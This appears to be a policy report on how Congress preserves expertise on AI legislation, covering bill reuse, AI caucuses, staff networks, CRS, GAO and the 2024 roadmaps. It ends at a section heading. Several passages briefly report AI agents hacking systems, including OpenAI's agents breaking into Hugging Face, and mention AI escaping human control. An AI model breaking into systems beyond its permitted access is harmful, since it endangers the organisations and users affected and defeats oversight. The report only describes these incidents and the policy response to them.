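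Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's framework of September 2023 was a short outline without bill text. It called for an independent body to license developers of advanced AI, legal liability for harm, export controls, transparency and protection for children. Two years later they introduced S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would have the Department of Energy test systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers who deployed such a system without taking part would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill kept licensing only as a possible later step. Protection for children went into a separate bill on chatbot companions in October 2025.

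Text-reuse software would find almost nothing in common between the outline and S. 2938, but the bill clearly grew out of the outline, because the same two senators kept working on the subject. They also kept adding reasons to pass the same text. Their September 2026 letter to congressional leaders cited recent hacks by swarms of AI agents as grounds for a vote, Solender reported.

The Thune–Klobuchar bill went further through Congress. John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act in November 2023. It sorted AI systems by how serious their uses were. Companies with "high-impact" systems would file transparency reports, and those with "critical-impact" systems would certify that they met testing standards from the Commerce Department. The Senate Commerce Committee approved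 the bill in July 2024, but it expired when that Congress ended. Thune then became majority leader, and Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, became chairman of the committee. In 2026 Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune were in talks about new AI legislation. Comparing any bill they produce with the 2023 text would show how much of the earlier work they reused. But because both original sponsors were involved in the talks, heavy reuse would be weak evidence that the text could last without them.

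A better test may come from the House. Representative Nathaniel Moran sponsored the AI Incident Reporting Act and joined Ted Lieu on the AI Kill Switch Act. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, have a draft that combines the two bills. Both bills are public, so their offices could have merged them without contacting either sponsor, but Lieu is also a Democrat, so a conversation seems more likely.

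The FRONTIER Act shows how lawmakers can try to add new material to a pending bill. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had been promoting it as a comprehensive AI law. After OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, asked for language on containing models and for a committee vote in September 2026, according to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.

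By December Trahan had a revised version, and there were also two stricter proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published in the AI policy publication Transformer, compares the three. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and would let states keep stricter laws. Trahan's version sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies, make developers liable for unintended actions by their models, and allow limits on the pace of capability growth.

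Approval before release resembles the licensing in the 2023 framework, and the Commerce Department had the leading role in Thune and Klobuchar's bill. Neither resemblance shows that the drafts borrowed from those earlier proposals, because licensing is an old regulatory idea and Commerce already houses the government's main AI testing body. The drafts are also easier to lose than the bills. The FRONTIER Act's text will stay on Congress.gov after the 119th Congress ends in January, but a discussion draft that nobody has introduced will survive only if someone keeps a copy.

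### Where shared wording comes from

Two AI bills introduced three years apart may share a long passage because both took it from current law. For example, Congress defined artificial intelligence in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and later bills often use that definition. The first step in comparing bills is therefore to remove any text that also appears in the U.S. Code or in dozens of unrelated bills.

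If the same aide wrote both passages, pay records should show that person leaving the first sponsor for the second between the two bills. Senator Cynthia Lummis's hiring of the fellow who had covered AI for Senator Mike Rounds is the kind of case to check. If wording from a Rounds bill appeared in a Lummis bill after the hire, that would suggest the fellow brought it but wouldn't prove it, because the two senators are in the same party and their offices talk to each other anyway.

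If two bills share text because both drew on an outside group's model bill, there should be a dated document that is older than both and contains phrases found in neither current law nor earlier bills. Wilkerson and colleagues suggested comparing legislation with such models, and the dissertation *Using Ideas As My Maps* makes a similar comparison with testimony at congressional hearings. An unusual clause that appears in several states' bills and in Congress also suggests a common source. *Text as Policy* uses an alignment method to measure similarity between state bills.

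Companies' contributions are harder to trace because lobbying reports show which bills a company lobbied on and roughly what it spent, but not what wording it proposed. A professional layout doesn't show that a House attorney examined the text, either. Burke said the House drafting office now has a "formatting only" track for clients who bring their own language and want no legal review, so a paragraph written by a lobbyist can look the same as any other bill text.

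Sponsors' own accounts, where they exist, help trace reused text. Representative Carolyn Maloney's website credited a section of the health law to her breastfeeding bill and Senator Jeff Merkley's, confirming what the software had found. The drafting offices' files would settle many of the other cases, but they are closed.

To test whether bill text preserves institutional memory, one could compare how often AI bills return when their original aides have left Congress with how often they return when those aides are still there. If the rates are similar, the public text is enough to revive a proposal. The edits to the new version give some sign of whether the office also understands it. An office that knows why S. 2938 used a threshold of 10^26 operations would ask whether that number still covers the systems it was worried about, while an office that had only downloaded the bill would probably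 leave the number alone.

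## The AI caucuses and cross-party networks of staff

A new aide who can't tell why an old AI bill sets a particular threshold has to ask someone, and aides in other offices are the most likely to know. The House and Senate AI caucuses, which are voluntary groups of members interested in AI, could in principle introduce them. The caucuses have no formal power over bills.

### Who leads the AI caucuses

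John Delaney, a Maryland Democrat, and Pete Olson, a Texas Republican, founded the House caucus in 2017. Its leaders since then have been:

| Congress | Chairs | Vice chairs |
|---|---|---|
| 115th (2017–18) | John Delaney, Pete Olson | – |
| 116th (2019–20) | Jerry McNerney, Pete Olson | – |
| 117th (2021–22) | Jerry McNerney, Anthony Gonzalez | Anna Eshoo, Michael McCaul |
| 118th (2023–24) | Anna Eshoo, Michael McCaul | Don Beyer, Jay Obernolte |
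| 119th (2025–26) | Don Beyer, Jay Obernolte, Michael McCaul, Doris Matsui | – |

At every handover, at least one incoming chair had already helped to lead the caucus. McCaul, a Texas Republican and its longest-serving leader, did not run again and leaves Congress in January 2027. Obernolte won re-election in November (Associated Press, *Republican Jay Obernolte wins reelection to U.S. House*), as did Matsui (CBS News, 2026). Beyer presumably expects to stay, since he helped to start a second AI caucus two weeks after the election.

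Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, founded the Senate AI Caucus in 2019. Mike Rounds of South Dakota became the Republican co-chair after Portman retired. Rounds has just won a third term, according to the Associated Press's *Republican Mike Rounds wins reelection to U.S. Senate from South Dakota* (2026), and Heinrich's term runs until January 2031, so both can continue as co-chairs. Democrats won the midterms, but because the caucus has a co-chair from each party, its leadership, unlike a committee's, doesn't have to change with the majority.

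Rank-and-file membership is less stable. The Senate AI Caucus' *Artificial Intelligence Caucus* lists 17 members, including Mitt Romney and Mike Braun, who left the Senate in January 2025. It also lists Jon Husted, who arrived that month, so someone updated the page without removing Romney and Braun. At least three of the other 15 (Joni Ernst, Cynthia Lummis and Gary Peters) leave in January 2027.

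### What the caucuses do

The House caucus mostly arranges for members and staff to hear from experts. While McNerney and Gonzalez were chairs, it also planned a series of forums around the country on AI education and research with the nonprofit SeedAI, according to the caucus's *Congressional AI Caucus Co-Chairs Announce Vice Chairs and New Core Initiative*.

The Senate caucus has been more involved in legislation. Its website credits it with 15 laws since 2019. Portman counted eight in 2020 alone (Nextgov, *New Session Sparks New Priorities for Senate AI Caucus*, 2021), so more than half date from a year when few voters were thinking about AI. The examples on the website set up a national AI research programme, made rules for the government's own use of AI, ordered an annual study of deepfakes, and dealt with AI training in the armed forces. All of these passed as part of the annual defence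 bill or a year-end spending bill.

However, individual members sponsored these bills, since a caucus can't, and it is hard to tell which would have failed without the caucus. None of the four examples restricts private developers of powerful models. The caucus is evidence that senators can make AI policy when the issue gets little attention, but weaker evidence that they can regulate AI companies at such times.

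Portman later wrote that he and Heinrich had started the caucus because the Senate needed "in-house expertise" on AI (Portman 2023, *Written Statement of Senator Rob Portman*). He submitted the statement to one of the Senate's closed AI forums almost a year after he had left the Senate. By then, the Senate could draw on what he knew only because someone there had invited him.

### Why caucuses have no staff

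*119th Congress Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs)* (2026), the Committee on House Administration's list of caucuses, names one aide beside each of the AI caucus's four chairs, and each aide works in that chair's office. Obernolte's aide is also the contact for a caucus on new kinds of aircraft. The websites belong to members too, with the Senate caucus's page on Heinrich's site and the House caucus's under Beyer's name. When McCaul's office closes in January, whoever handles the caucus there will need another job.

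Caucuses used to be able to hire staff. In 1979 the House began to certify some of them as legislative service organizations, which could have office space and full-time staff, paid for largely from members' office allowances. By 1987 there were 30 of these organizations, including the Environmental and Energy Study Conference, with 235 members, and the Congressional Clearinghouse on the Future, with 100.

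The Republicans who took over the House in January 1995 abolished them all. Roll Call's *Caucus Secrets* (2010) lists 28 groups and a claimed saving of $5 million a year, out of $206 million from all staff cuts that year. Republican leaders said many of the groups were special interests living off the taxpayer. Their replacements, called congressional member organizations, have only limited use of official resources, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Member Organizations* (2017).

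The number of registered House caucuses then grew from 56 in 1995–96 to 306 in 2007–08, and the 2026 list includes one for compost and one for skiing. Since 2015 the House has again allowed a few large caucuses to pool members' office funds for shared staff, but the AI caucus lists only its chairs' aides.

Clarke (2018), in *Congressional capacity and the abolition of legislative service organizations*, used the abolition to estimate how much the staff had helped. It was a useful test because it took staff from some House members and not others on the same day. Clarke compared how effective the organizations' leaders were at passing bills, before and after 1995, with similar members of the same party who had no such staff.

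The leaders became less effective, falling between 26 and 86 places in a ranking of all House members, depending on the statistical model. Chairing a subcommittee was worth about 73 places. The smallest estimated fall was barely statistically significant, on a test that allowed for a fall but not a rise. Leaders of the Democratic Study Group, which had supplied Democrats with research, had been unusually good at getting bills out of committee, but they lost most of that advantage. The group soon disbanded.

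In *Losing staff can make you a less effective lawmaker*, a plainer account of the study, Clarke acknowledges that the example is dated and hard to separate from everything else that changed in 1995. The leaders also lost a position of influence along with some staff, and the estimates can't separate the two effects. The study measures what happened to the leaders, but the bigger loss of knowledge may have been among the many ordinary members who used to read the research. Even so, it is the best available evidence that caucus staff were useful, and the AI caucuses have never had any staff.

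### When an aide changes offices

Knowledge passes most reliably between offices when an aide moves from one to the other. After the Senate Democratic leader Tom Daschle lost his seat in 2004, Barack Obama, who had just been elected to the Senate, hired Daschle's chief of staff, Pete Rouse, which kept Rouse's knowledge of the Senate in the chamber.

Montgomery and Nyhan (2017), in *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the U.S. House of Representatives*, tested whether such moves make the two offices more alike. They used staff directories to find every senior or policy aide in a House member's personal office, and treated two members as linked in a given Congress if the same aide had worked for both in that Congress or the previous two. They then fitted this model to each Congress from 1997 to 2010:

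y = ρWy + Xβ + ε

Here y is each member's score, either for legislative effectiveness or for how liberal or conservative their votes were. Wy is the average score of the member's linked colleagues, X contains other influences such as seniority and party, and ε is the unexplained remainder. The number of interest is ρ (rho). If ρ is 0.1, a member whose linked colleagues score one point higher on average should score a tenth of a point higher, other things being equal. The table shows ρ for all seven Congresses combined, with 95 percent intervals.

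| Aides who create the link | Legislative effectiveness | Voting record |
|---|---|---|
| Senior aides only | 0.043 (0.010 to 0.096) | −0.003 (−0.029 to 0.020) |
| Senior and policy aides | 0.013 (−0.015 to 0.037) | 0.028 (0.013 to 0.047) |

Members who had shared a senior aide, such as a chief of staff, were slightly more alike in effectiveness. When policy aides were included, that similarity was too weak to detect, but a small similarity in voting appeared. Montgomery and Nyhan suggest, plausibly, that senior aides negotiate while policy aides advise on the hundreds of obscure votes, though they had no firm prediction beforehand about which group would matter. The aide who handles AI is usually a legislative assistant, and so belongs to the policy group, which had no clear effect on whether bills advance.

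Offices that think alike may also hire each other's staff. Montgomery and Nyhan checked for this in two ways. They found that offices that had shared junior aides, who have little influence on legislation, were no more alike than chance would suggest. They also looked at pairs of offices that would share a senior aide within the next two Congresses but hadn't yet, since any resemblance the aide causes shouldn't appear before the aide moves. The combined estimate for these pairs was 0.027, which is not reliably different from zero, but its interval includes the 0.043 they found for actual moves. They concede that the resemblance probably reflects both influence and like-minded hiring.

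The doubt is greatest for the Congress of 2003–04, the paper's example of the size of the effect. In that Congress ρ was 0.193, by far the highest of the seven, and a link to a committee chair was associated with an extra 0.44 points of effectiveness. But the estimate for aides who had not yet moved was even higher, at 0.215. With the combined ρ of 0.043, the same calculation gives about 0.08 points.

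For AI, the number of staff moves may be more informative. Only 12 percent of senior and policy aides ever held such a job with two or more House members, and fewer than 50 out of 12,938 worked for both parties. When Montgomery and Nyhan tried to map moves among specialists in a single subject, they found only a handful per Congress even in the most common subjects. AI must have had fewer still, though the years since 2023 could look different. Lummis's hiring of the fellow who had covered AI for Rounds fits the usual pattern, since the two senators are both Republicans and members of the Senate caucus.

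### Where AI staff from different parties meet

Aides almost never change parties, so an AI aide can learn from the other side only through conversation. Some of these conversations happen at caucus briefings. Stanford University also runs a summer course on AI for congressional staff from both parties, and aides can join staff associations, clubs for people who work on the same subject or share a background.

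Fellowships may do more than the caucuses to connect staff across parties. TechCongress trains its fellows together before they join Democratic and Republican offices, so each starts the job knowing a dozen or so technologists across the two parties' offices. Most former fellows no longer work in Congress, but they remain useful contacts as long as they remember the work and are willing to help.

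Some evidence suggests that briefings also influence people who don't attend them. When the political scientist Adam Zelizer briefed state legislators on pending bills, both they and the colleagues who shared their offices became more likely to cosponsor those bills, according to the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*. However, those colleagues worked in the same room and had a decision to make soon. Nobody seems to have tested whether an AI briefing still affects anyone two or three years later.

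### The letter of September 2026

On 16 September 2026, ten House members released a letter asking Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, to take up AI legislation immediately. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026) lists the signers: seven Democrats (Don Beyer, Lori Trahan, Ted Lieu, Sara Jacobs, Gabe Amo, Valerie Foushee and Veronica Escobar) and three Republicans (Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Brian Fitzpatrick). The signers cited recent disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and complained that OpenAI had taken about a week to learn that its model had hacked into Hugging Face.

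Beyer and Obernolte chair the AI caucus. It is hard to establish whether the other eight are members, because the House publishes only the names of caucus officers and each caucus keeps its own membership list. Six of the ten (Beyer, Obernolte, Lieu, Jacobs, Foushee and Franklin) had served on the House's 24-member AI task force in 2024. Ten House members picked at random would usually include one such person or none.

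The group could form within days of the September warnings partly because most of its members had already worked together. But the letter asked for legislation on oversight, security and transparency in general, so signers who were promoting different bills didn't have to agree on one. The House left for its recess a day early without acting.

A letter like this needs only people who know and trust each other, while reviving a bill takes someone who remembers what the last negotiation settled. Congress can lose those relationships and that memory at different rates. Suppose a Democratic and a Republican aide worked out a clause together in 2023, and each has the 68 percent chance of staying in Congress through an election that Fong and colleagues found for aides whose bosses win. If their departures are independent, the chance that both are still there after two elections is about 21 percent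 (0.46 × 0.46), and the chance that at least one is still there is about 71 percent. The working relationship has probably ended, but somebody can probably still explain the clause. A caucus would help most by keeping track of who that is, though a roster that still includes Romney, who has left the Senate, is a reason to doubt that it would.

The newest caucus has the same weakness so far. Beyer, Nathaniel Moran and the California Democrat George Whitesides launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus on 19 November 2026. Neither Moran nor Whitesides had signed the September letter, so the group of members involved has grown. Seven of the caucus's 26 founding members are Republicans, and it plans to have developers, independent experts and officials brief members on AI incidents, according to *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026). House caucuses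 must register again in each Congress, so this one will need to do so about six weeks after its launch. Keeping dated notes of its briefings somewhere other than a member's own website would take almost no work, and the notes would remain available after its founders' aides had left.

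## The Congressional Research Service and the Government Accountability Office as standing sources of AI expertise

Two of Congress's support agencies, the Congressional Research Service (CRS) and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), employ analysts who stay with a subject for years, whereas a caucus has no staff to keep its notes. CRS is part of the Library of Congress, and GAO has had a large science team as well as its auditors since 2019. Their analysts will still be there in January 2027, when Democrats take over the Senate and dozens of members' offices close.

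### What happens when an aide asks about AI

Any member or committee may ask CRS a question, usually through an aide. An analyst answers by phone, in a briefing or in a memo written for that office alone. The Committee on House Administration's *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing* quotes CRS director Karen Donfried's promise to members in June 2026: "No one is ever going to know what any of you asked CRS." If there isn't time for a fully cited memo, CRS calls the aide, asks what the member most urgently needs to know, and sends that.

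This secrecy keeps real AI requests out of public view, so the example here is hypothetical. An aide has two days to find out whether AI companies could share safety findings without breaking antitrust law.

1. She opens the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence*, a running list of CRS publications on the subject, and finds a short legal note by Jay Sykes on exactly this question. It may be all she needs.
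2. If her boss has a draft exemption in mind, she calls CRS and asks for a memo on that text.
3. CRS tells her that two days is too short for a full memo and offers a call with the analyst.
4. The advice goes to her office alone. If an aide from the other party asks the same thing a week later, the analyst can use the same research but can't mention the first request.

Any member may also write to GAO, but GAO takes work in a set order. Tasks that Congress writes into laws or committee reports, known as mandates, come first, followed by requests from party and committee leaders and then everyone else's. Mandates make up about half of the work under way, according to Brown (2026), in *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*. (Orice Williams Brown is GAO's acting head.)

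GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) describes how a committee's aides sent the agency several AI bills that they were preparing for markup. GAO's specialists commented on the drafts, sometimes within 24 hours, and continued for six months until the committee met. In July 2024 they also answered a committee chair in less than a day about another AI draft. The Senate Commerce Committee approved Thune and Klobuchar's AI bill that same month, but GAO names neither of the committees it advised, so outsiders cannot tell whether its advice shaped that bill. Across 2023 and 2024, GAO gave technical advice on AI at least 67 times.

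| Form of answer | Time | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| CRS call, briefing or memo | By the office's deadline, if possible | That office |
| CRS report or legal note | Varies; CRS revises many of them | Everyone |
| GAO advice on a draft bill | As little as 24 hours | The office that asked |
| GAO two-page "Spotlight" | About three months | Everyone |
| GAO audit | Three to nine months when GAO hurries | Everyone |
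| GAO technology assessment | Longer than a Spotlight | Everyone |

### GAO's science team

GAO set up its Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team in January 2019 with 49 people, and in March 2025 it expected to have 175 by the end of that year. The staff includes biologists, chemists and aerospace engineers, and 42 have PhDs. Technology assessments, the team's longest reports, explain a technology and set out what policymakers could do about it. GAO began writing them in 2002, after Congress had closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which pioneered them.

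Brown's testimony lists 44 assessments that GAO has finished or begun since 2019, and eight have artificial intelligence in the title. Three of the eight are about generative AI (its commercial development, its training techniques, and its effects on people and the environment), three are about medicine, and the other two are about natural hazards and cybersecurity. None of the titles mentions systems that escape human control or help someone build a weapon. An aide working on those risks will find good explanations of how the models are made but less about the risks themselves.

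GAO's 2021 AI Accountability Framework has lasted unusually well. It groups its advice under four headings: governance, data, performance and monitoring. GAO wrote it more than a year before ChatGPT came out and still relied on it in January 2026 for testimony on using AI to catch fraud (*Fraud and Improper Payments*, 2026). Because GAO wrote it for organizations that use AI, mainly government bodies, it is little help to an aide who wants to regulate the companies that build the most powerful models.

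GAO also tracks whether agencies carry out its recommendations. Its science team made 210 in audits between 2019 and early 2025. Agencies agreed with 194 of them and had carried out 94. Those not yet carried out stay on a public list, where a new aide can look up what GAO recommended and whether agencies have acted on it. Congress keeps no similar list of the AI proposals that its members drop.

Congress chooses most of GAO's topics, since its requests and mandates take up at least 95 percent of the agency's resources. GAO's science team meets with the relevant committees twice a year to hear what they want. But GAO often starts technology assessments itself, so that one report can serve several committees. Federal agencies and outside experts from industry, universities and nonprofits review each assessment before GAO publishes it.

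### CRS's running reports on AI

CRS's AI work spans many subjects. By April 2026 its running list of that work, which Laurie Harris and Rachael Roan compile, had headings for health care, infrastructure, patents and the right to control one's own likeness. Later entries cover AI companions, algorithmic discrimination, criminal law and Executive Order 14409, on controlling advanced AI.

CRS often revises a report instead of writing a new one. *Science and Technology Issues for the 119th Congress* (Blevins and Gallo, 2025) lists oversight of new commercial uses of AI among the questions Congress might face. CRS published a new version a year later, and EveryCRSReport.com marks the changes between the two, so readers can see how CRS's account of an issue developed.

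Every report also lists its authors, so a new aide who wants to know what Congress has tried on AI can see whom to call. That person may have covered the subject for years. Harris, for example, also wrote CRS's general reports on AI in 2021 and 2023, for two earlier Congresses.

### How long the analysts stay

By a rough comparison, GAO staff appear to stay longer than members' aides. GAO's workforce fell from 3,556 full-time-equivalent employees in fiscal 2025 to 3,353 in fiscal 2026, or about 6 percent, in a year when it was paying people to leave. If 6 percent left every year, nearly eight of ten analysts who worked on AI in 2023 would still be at GAO four years later (10 × 0.94⁴ ≈ 7.8). At the rates Fong and colleagues found, fewer than five of ten aides would still work anywhere in Congress after two elections, even if their bosses kept winning.

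The true departure rate is probably higher, because new hires hide some of the losses. But even at 12 percent a year, six of the ten analysts would remain. A steady 12 percent also implies an average stay of about eight years, while the average congressional staffer in the 2017 and 2019 surveys had served 3.1 years.

The GAO science team that includes its AI specialists grew from 49 to about 175 people in six years, so more than two-thirds of its members had joined in that time, though some had moved over from elsewhere in GAO.

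### What nonpartisan analysts may not do

CRS analysts may not tell a member which bill to support. They set out the options and the arguments on each side, and they do this for both sides of the same fight. They don't write bills to order, which is the job of the Offices of the Legislative Counsel, and they risk their jobs if they argue in public. In 2009 the Library of Congress dismissed Morris Davis, a CRS manager, over an op-ed and a letter to the editor about trials for Guantánamo detainees. (He sued, and the Library eventually settled.)

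GAO has more freedom than CRS because its auditors can make recommendations when there is a law, a standard or an agency's own plan to measure the agency against. No such criteria exist for whether Congress should license AI developers, so on questions like that GAO's technology assessments offer "policy options" instead. A 2023 assessment of regenerative medicine listed 11.

These rules affect what knowledge the agencies can pass on. Suppose an aide in the 120th Congress asks CRS about licensing AI developers. CRS can tell her how other regulators approve products before sale, what arguments were made in 2023, and which bills have proposed something similar. She won't learn which senator would have given up licensing in exchange for legal liability. An analyst who advised on several drafts may have a fair idea, but confidentiality prevents the analyst from telling her.

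The same rules also make the agencies useful to both parties. A committee's new majority can consult the analysts who advised the old one, but it would be unlikely to consult the old majority's aides.

### Money, staff and leadership in 2025 and 2026

GAO asked for $933 million for fiscal 2026, 15 percent more than the year before, partly to rebuild its staff and expand its science work, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Wants 15% Budget Jump for Staff Adds, Fraud, Cyber Work*. House appropriators instead proposed a 40 percent cut, according to FedScoop's *GAO's IT division has been 'hard hit' by departures*. Congress settled on $811.9 million, the same as the year before, while pay and health insurance costs kept rising. Almost 200 employees left. Even the $860 million that GAO wants for fiscal 2027 would support only 3,210 full-time employees, about 10 percent fewer than at the end of fiscal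 2024.

Brown told House appropriators that the losses had hit GAO's "Information Technology Group" particularly hard. She may have meant the staff who run GAO's own computers, or the team that audits information technology and cybersecurity. If she meant the audit team, GAO's AI work has suffered directly, because that team helped write its AI reports. She also warned that GAO might take longer to start new work.

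GAO has protected its AI work to some extent, since Brown named emerging science and technology as one of five priorities for 2027. But the projection of 175 people on the science team predates the departures. If the team shrank at the same rate as the rest of GAO, it would have about 160 people in 2027, still more than three times its 2019 size.

CRS has about 596 staff, and its budget has been largely flat for several years, though these figures need some caution because they come from Citizen Portal, which publishes machine-written summaries of public meetings. For fiscal 2027 CRS asked for an extra $3.5 million, including $1.6 million a year for AI. The AI money would pay for software and five data scientists and developers to help CRS use AI in its own work. It would not add analysts who understand the risks of AI, although a few of the new hires might help with that too. Separately,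 the Library wants $5.4 million for an AI platform that would serve CRS, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026). The House Appropriations Committee approved its legislative branch bill in May 2026 by 34 votes to 28, and the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* records no later vote.

The larger uncertainty is who will run GAO. The comptroller general, who heads the agency, serves a single 15-year term, and Gene Dodaro's ended in December 2025. By law, a bipartisan congressional commission recommends at least three candidates to the president. Republicans skipped this step, according to *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO* (Krawzak, 2026). On 16 November 2026 President Trump nominated Eric Ueland, a senior official in the White House budget office, which GAO has repeatedly accused of illegally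 withholding money that Congress approved.

Heckman (2026) reports in *Trump's GAO pick advanced by committee* that the committee approved Ueland, but Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, kept the nomination out of a group vote. Anderson (2026) wrote in *GAO Watchdog* on 5 December that Senate leaders had left Ueland out of the package of nominees they hoped to confirm before the session ended. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, has promised a bipartisan search once Democrats control the Senate, so Brown may stay on for some time.

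A comptroller general can't easily change most of GAO's work, because Congress requests nearly all of it. But GAO starts many assessments on its own initiative, so a comptroller general who thought AI risk was a distraction could stop starting ones on AI without refusing any request. And if Democrats came to see GAO as an arm of the White House, they would stop relying on it as a common source of facts, whatever its analysts wrote.

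### Whether aides use and trust them

CRS gives about 75,000 custom answers a year, according to Citizen Portal's summary of the June hearing, or roughly 140 for every voting member of Congress. GAO gave technical help about 640 times in fiscal 2025, and a third of that help concerned spending law. The two agencies may count differently, but CRS is clearly the everyday source for aides in an ordinary office.

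There is less evidence about trust. *State of the Congress 2024* (Goldschmidt, 2024) reports a survey for the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that advises congressional offices. The share of senior staff who were "very satisfied" with their access to nonpartisan expertise inside Congress rose by 20 percentage points between 2022 and 2023, the largest improvement in the survey. Two surveys of this size could differ by about 12 points by chance, so the rise is probably real for the kind of people who answered.

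But only 138 of some 2,700 invited staff answered, and more than half of them had worked in Congress for over ten years. The legislative assistants who usually handle AI have often held their posts for little more than a year. The question also covered every subject and every nonpartisan office together, so the answers can't show whether aides trust CRS or GAO on AI in particular.

Critics think CRS is too slow and too closed. The American Governance Institute (2026) urged the House committee to press CRS for timelier analysis, usable data and more openness about work that isn't truly confidential. Bryan Steil, the committee's Republican chairman, said aides were coming to expect more tailored analysis as companies sell AI tools to Capitol Hill.

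The complaint that CRS and GAO are slow is fair for published reports. A GAO Spotlight begun during the alarm of September 2026 would have come out in December, after the House recess and the election. The complaint is weaker for private advice, which both agencies can give in a day or so if an aide knows to ask.

CRS's caution is clearest in its own use of AI. It tested six AI models over two years on about 1,000 bills, and under 3 percent of the summaries met its standards, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026). Donfried advised members to come to CRS before a chatbot. The result probably understates what today's models can do, since some of those tested must have been old by the time Donfried reported it. CRS planned to test five AI products in fiscal 2027. Aides are already using AI. Representative Anna Paulina Luna said that "most staff" use it, after one of her amendment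 summaries went to the House Rules Committee with the words "Claude responded" still in it.

The slow summaries also make it harder for Congress to draw on its past work on AI. CRS has about 12 analysts to summarize the roughly 17,000 bills that members introduce in a typical Congress, or some 1,400 per analyst. It therefore starts with bills that are about to reach the floor, and it covers about 97 percent of those. Most AI bills die in committee, so they get low priority. An aide who wants to revive one in 2027 may have only the full text to work from.

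## What survived when party control changed: the 2024 Senate roadmap and House task force report

Most of the offices that bargain over AI bills belong to one party, unlike the support agencies. In 2024 each chamber finished a long bipartisan study of AI and published recommendations for Congress. Within five weeks of the second set, a different party controlled the Senate and the White House, so the two documents are a fair test of how a change of control affects unfinished work.

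### The Senate roadmap

Democrats Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, and Martin Heinrich ran the Senate's AI study with Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. They worked alongside the committees because AI doesn't fit within any single committee's remit. *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the report of their Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, describes briefings for senators in the summer of 2023, including the first classified all-senators briefing solely on AI. Nine "AI Insight Forums" followed that autumn, with more than 150 outside experts, including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and several union leaders. Senators moderated the forums, and relevant Senate staff could attend.

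The senators published their roadmap on 15 May 2024. It is mostly a list of things they encouraged committees to consider, sometimes citing specific bills. The largest request was for at least $32 billion a year for AI work outside defence. They took that figure from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body that finished its work in 2021. Eric Schmidt, the commission's former chair, was a guest at the first forum, which may help explain why senators still had the number in mind.

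IBM's chief executive praised the roadmap, but it also drew a good deal of criticism, which Miller and Hendrix (2024) collected in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*. The complaint that Schumer kept the press and public out of the forums has lasted. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) argue in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that this was a consequential mistake and contributed to the failure of the bills that followed.

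The forums' secrecy is a more convincing explanation for the thin record they left than for the bills' failure. Two Senate committees approved AI bills in open session that July, and a few Republican senators then kept them out of larger bills. The roadmap's appendix lists the forums' guests and links to their written statements, but the Senate released no full account of the discussions. An aide who arrives in 2027 can read what an expert submitted in advance, but not what a senator asked or which objection changed somebody's mind.

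### The House task force

Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, set up the House task force in February 2024 and appointed 12 members each. Jay Obernolte chaired it, with Ted Lieu as co-chair. The members came from 20 committees, according to DLA Piper's *House AI Task Force unveils report with focus on sectoral regulatory framework*. They met more than 100 experts and published their report on 17 December 2024. It has 15 chapters, 66 findings and 89 recommendations by the count in Iyer and Hendrix (2024), *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report*. (The law firm Steptoe counted 85 recommendations.)

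The task force generally preferred to let existing regulators handle AI in their own fields, such as medicine or banking. It finished six weeks after the election, so its members knew who would be president when they settled the final text.

It is hard to find out who did the staff work on either document. Lieu thanked staff for "tremendous" work in a statement published by Hakeem Jeffries's office (2024), but didn't name anyone. Schumer thanked the staffs of Rounds and Young in a December speech printed in the Congressional Record (2024), also without naming anyone.

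### What they said about severe risk

The Senate's eighth forum was about long-term risks and how to prevent "AI doomsday scenarios", as Schumer put it in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On Today’s Bipartisan AI Insight Forums*. The roadmap is more cautious. It asks companies to test their systems and to hold back any that can't meet industry standards. It also asks committees to:

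- work out when the law should require testing before release
- build rules around what systems can do, covering short-, medium- and long-term risks
- decide when a system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, as it does nuclear weapons data
- define artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most mental work), estimate its likelihood and dangers, and write a policy based on the answers.

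The AGI item sits in the national security chapter, directly before one about space debris. None of the four would have been binding, but together they made a reasonable research plan that a committee could have started on immediately.

The House report has no chapter on systems that escape human control. The task force came closest in its chapter on open models, which anyone can download, where it told Congress to concentrate on demonstrable harms and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. In the national security chapter, it asked for "robust oversight" of the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy, led by the Armed Services Committee, The Washington Times (2024) reported. The members wrote that they had not fully explored many significant issues, according to Claims Journal's *US House Task Force Releases ‘Blueprint’ for Federal AI Responsibility* (2024), and Lieu called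 the report only a first step.

### What changed in January 2025

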